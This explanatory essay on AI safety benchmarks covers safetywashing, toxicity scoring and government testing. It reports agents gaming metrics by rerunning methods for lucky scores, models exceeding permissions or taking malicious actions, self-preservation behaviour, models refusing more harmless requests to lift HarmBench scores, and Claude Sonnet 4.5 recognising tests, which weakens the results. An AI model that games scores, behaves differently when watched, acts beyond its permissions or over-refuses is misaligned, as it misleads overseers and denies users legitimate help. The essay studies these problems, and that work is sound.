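If a safety benchmark has a correlation this high, a company can raise its score by training a larger model and then report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not it is deliberate. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias. Some of its questions check reading comprehension and have answers stated in the text, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric.

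A safety benchmark may still be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case the score is right and safety researchers can work on something else. The correlation also can't explain the gain when a training method raises one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that people will keep making such careful comparisons once a metric becomes popular.

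A low correlation proves even less, since a test that gave out random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives 60% as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another answers 95% correctly but always gives 85%. The Brier score, a common metric, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.06 for the second, which scores better despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric that measured only calibration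 error had a correlation of 0.20.

### Later tests of the same idea

Newer studies mostly find a weaker link, at least in tests of what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between model quality and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour in its first 21 models, meaning that more capable models tended to behave better. With 40 models the correlation shrank to −0.16, although the margin of error included the original result. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation averaged close to zero.

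These results fit the 2024 study, which also found that tests of behaviour had little in common with tests of knowledge. But the relationship between the two can change as companies train models differently, so a benchmark needs rechecking with each generation of models.

"Safety" may not be a single quality either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation, while a single factor explained only 47%. One of the three was how readily a model refuses requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that sound harmful. A company could therefore improve its HarmBench score by making its model refuse more requests, whether harmful or not.

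Desai and colleagues compared safety benchmarks as well as benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge. They report that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, a bias test had a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test. But when they analyzed individual questions, they found that those two tests measured different things, and they describe the overall links between the safety and capability groups as weak or negative. Their evidence that safety tests give inconsistent results is therefore stronger than their evidence that these tests measure capability.

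### Toxicity scores from a single tool

For almost ten years, researchers have usually relied on Perspective API to judge whether a text is toxic. This free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts gives language models the beginnings of sentences and uses Perspective API to score their continuations. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the service as the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, despite its known biases. Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026.

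*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. The service was easy to use, covered 18 languages and carried Google's name. Once RealToxicityPrompts and the HELM collection included it, researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones, much as translation researchers needed BLEU. Choosing it was often reasonable, since it also detected hate speech better than academic models did in real-world tests, though still poorly.

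Jigsaw could change its toxicity-scoring tool, Perspective API, without researchers noticing. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reported what happened when RealToxicityPrompts was rescored with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test, even though HELM had been running for only about six months. The least toxic models were hardly affected.

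Using one tool for several jobs also hid its mistakes. An early version of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. If developers filter training data with such a tool, they remove such sentences, and the model learns to avoid the subject. If they then grade the model with the same tool, it gets a better score for avoiding the subject. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) urged caution about using Perspective to benchmark language models.

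Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so people can still study how it behaved, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model. They argue that a field should build and govern its own measuring tools, and that the obstacle is more a lack of credit for such work than a technical problem. Kraft helped write both this paper and "The Benchmark Trap", so their judgements are not independent, but the rescoring results came from other researchers.

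### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recognising a test

Changes to Perspective made its scores unreliable. A safety test can also become unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, describes one such case.

One of the tests put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations where it had a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

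To see whether this affected the result, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent fake or fictional situations. Some of these directions were SAE features. The researchers weakened one direction at a time and ran the test again. The model mentioned being tested less often, and weakening some directions made it misbehave. The misbehaviour rate was between 0% and 5% for most directions and reached 8–9% in the worst case. Weakening ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the cause probably wasn't general damage to the model.

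Neither the 0% nor the 8–9% is precise. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in 100 trials. The researchers also tried 14 directions, so luck probably inflated the highest rate a little. The effect also depended on the test. Weakening these directions raised the rate from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

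Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains only part of the model's improvement over earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, agrees that it isn't the main explanation, because the model also improved in situations where it couldn't have known it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found less deception than in other models but could not rule out that test recognition was part of the reason.

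Anthropic also says the 100 situations closely resembled ones it had used in training, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than a perfect score on unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic has since stopped relying on some of its older tests. The report for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, omitted the full results of a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing people for crimes because the model so often recognised the scenarios. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

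### AI agents that optimise safety scores

People need weeks or months to adapt their methods to a benchmark, but AI agents can do it in hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and used the score to decide what to do next.

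The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of them. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is 0.

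For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all checks with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in long, difficult conversations. But when the agents optimised just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is direct evidence for using several measures, because only the number of targets changed.

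The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the methods of six human researchers averaged 20%. But the human researchers had to submit a method without seeing any results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

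Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported. People can miss such behaviour, though. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from a team at Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well but did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

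The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. When the researchers accepted only methods that seemed novel, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. This supports continuing to pursue some alternatives, but not the idea that unusual methods are generally better.

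Agents can work this quickly only on problems that already have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new or too rare to have one, and that progress on those could fall behind.

### Can models judge research that has no score?

One way round this would be to have AI models judge which research ideas are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of safety research proposals, all written by an AI model. For each pair, each model tested had to predict which proposal an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

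Even Fable 5's score of 60% may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed at random, the best would have scored close to 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, which suggests some real ability.

The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. When the researchers first rated the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they were confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. *TASTE* therefore measures agreement on the clearer cases, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal.

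*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, then measured how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics that people went on to study, but much worse at finding the specific approaches they took. This measure is biased towards what a community already likes, so it could give a low score to a good idea that everyone else had missed. The researchers checked for this with blinded expert reviews, and the proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, although experts from the same community may share its blind spots.

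### From laboratories to governments

Governments also need safety tests, and they often start from ones that companies and researchers have already made. Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, so a score can affect whether a company may sell its product. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign its safety chapter to evaluating their most powerful models with state-of-the-art methods. It mentions benchmarks as one such method but does not specify which tests to use.

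The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, using some of Anthropic's scenarios and an early version of an auditing tool that Anthropic had shared. The institute designed its own automated judge and found that Sonnet 4 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times as often as Sonnet 4.5. It also warned that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, up from 3.5% for Sonnet 4.

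Anthropic later released the tool as Petri, and within a year the company's own agents were optimising for it. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the Petri score of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the researchers used the same audit to guide and judge the work. If a government institute used Petri to check a model trained this way, a good result would be less informative than it was for Sonnet 4.5.

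Governments also influence benchmarks. AIR-Bench 2024 takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies, which makes it easy to relate a score to a rule. AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now lists the benchmark as saturated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates the prompts, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still got perfect scores, because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect people who use the models through the companies' services, but the scores don't measure how the models would behave if a prompt got past a filter.

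Shared tests make it easier to hold companies to account. The institute could compare Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models only because it ran the same scenarios on all of them. A company that chose its own tests could quietly drop one on which it did badly. But when a test is fixed and public, developers can train for it, knowingly or not, and a model may learn to recognise it. Regulators could publish the method and scoring rules but keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly. The independent auditors that Kaplan wants inside AI companies could then check whether a developer had trained on similar scenarios. Scores from different years would be harder to compare, however, and the public would have to trust whoever held the scenarios.

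The release of GPT-6 Astra shows why a second tester is useful. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when given a very difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, reports that the UK institute's simulations found Astra taking malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether it was allowed to use the internet. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations, but if nobody else had tested the model, readers could easily have mistaken OpenAI's 0% for a general finding.
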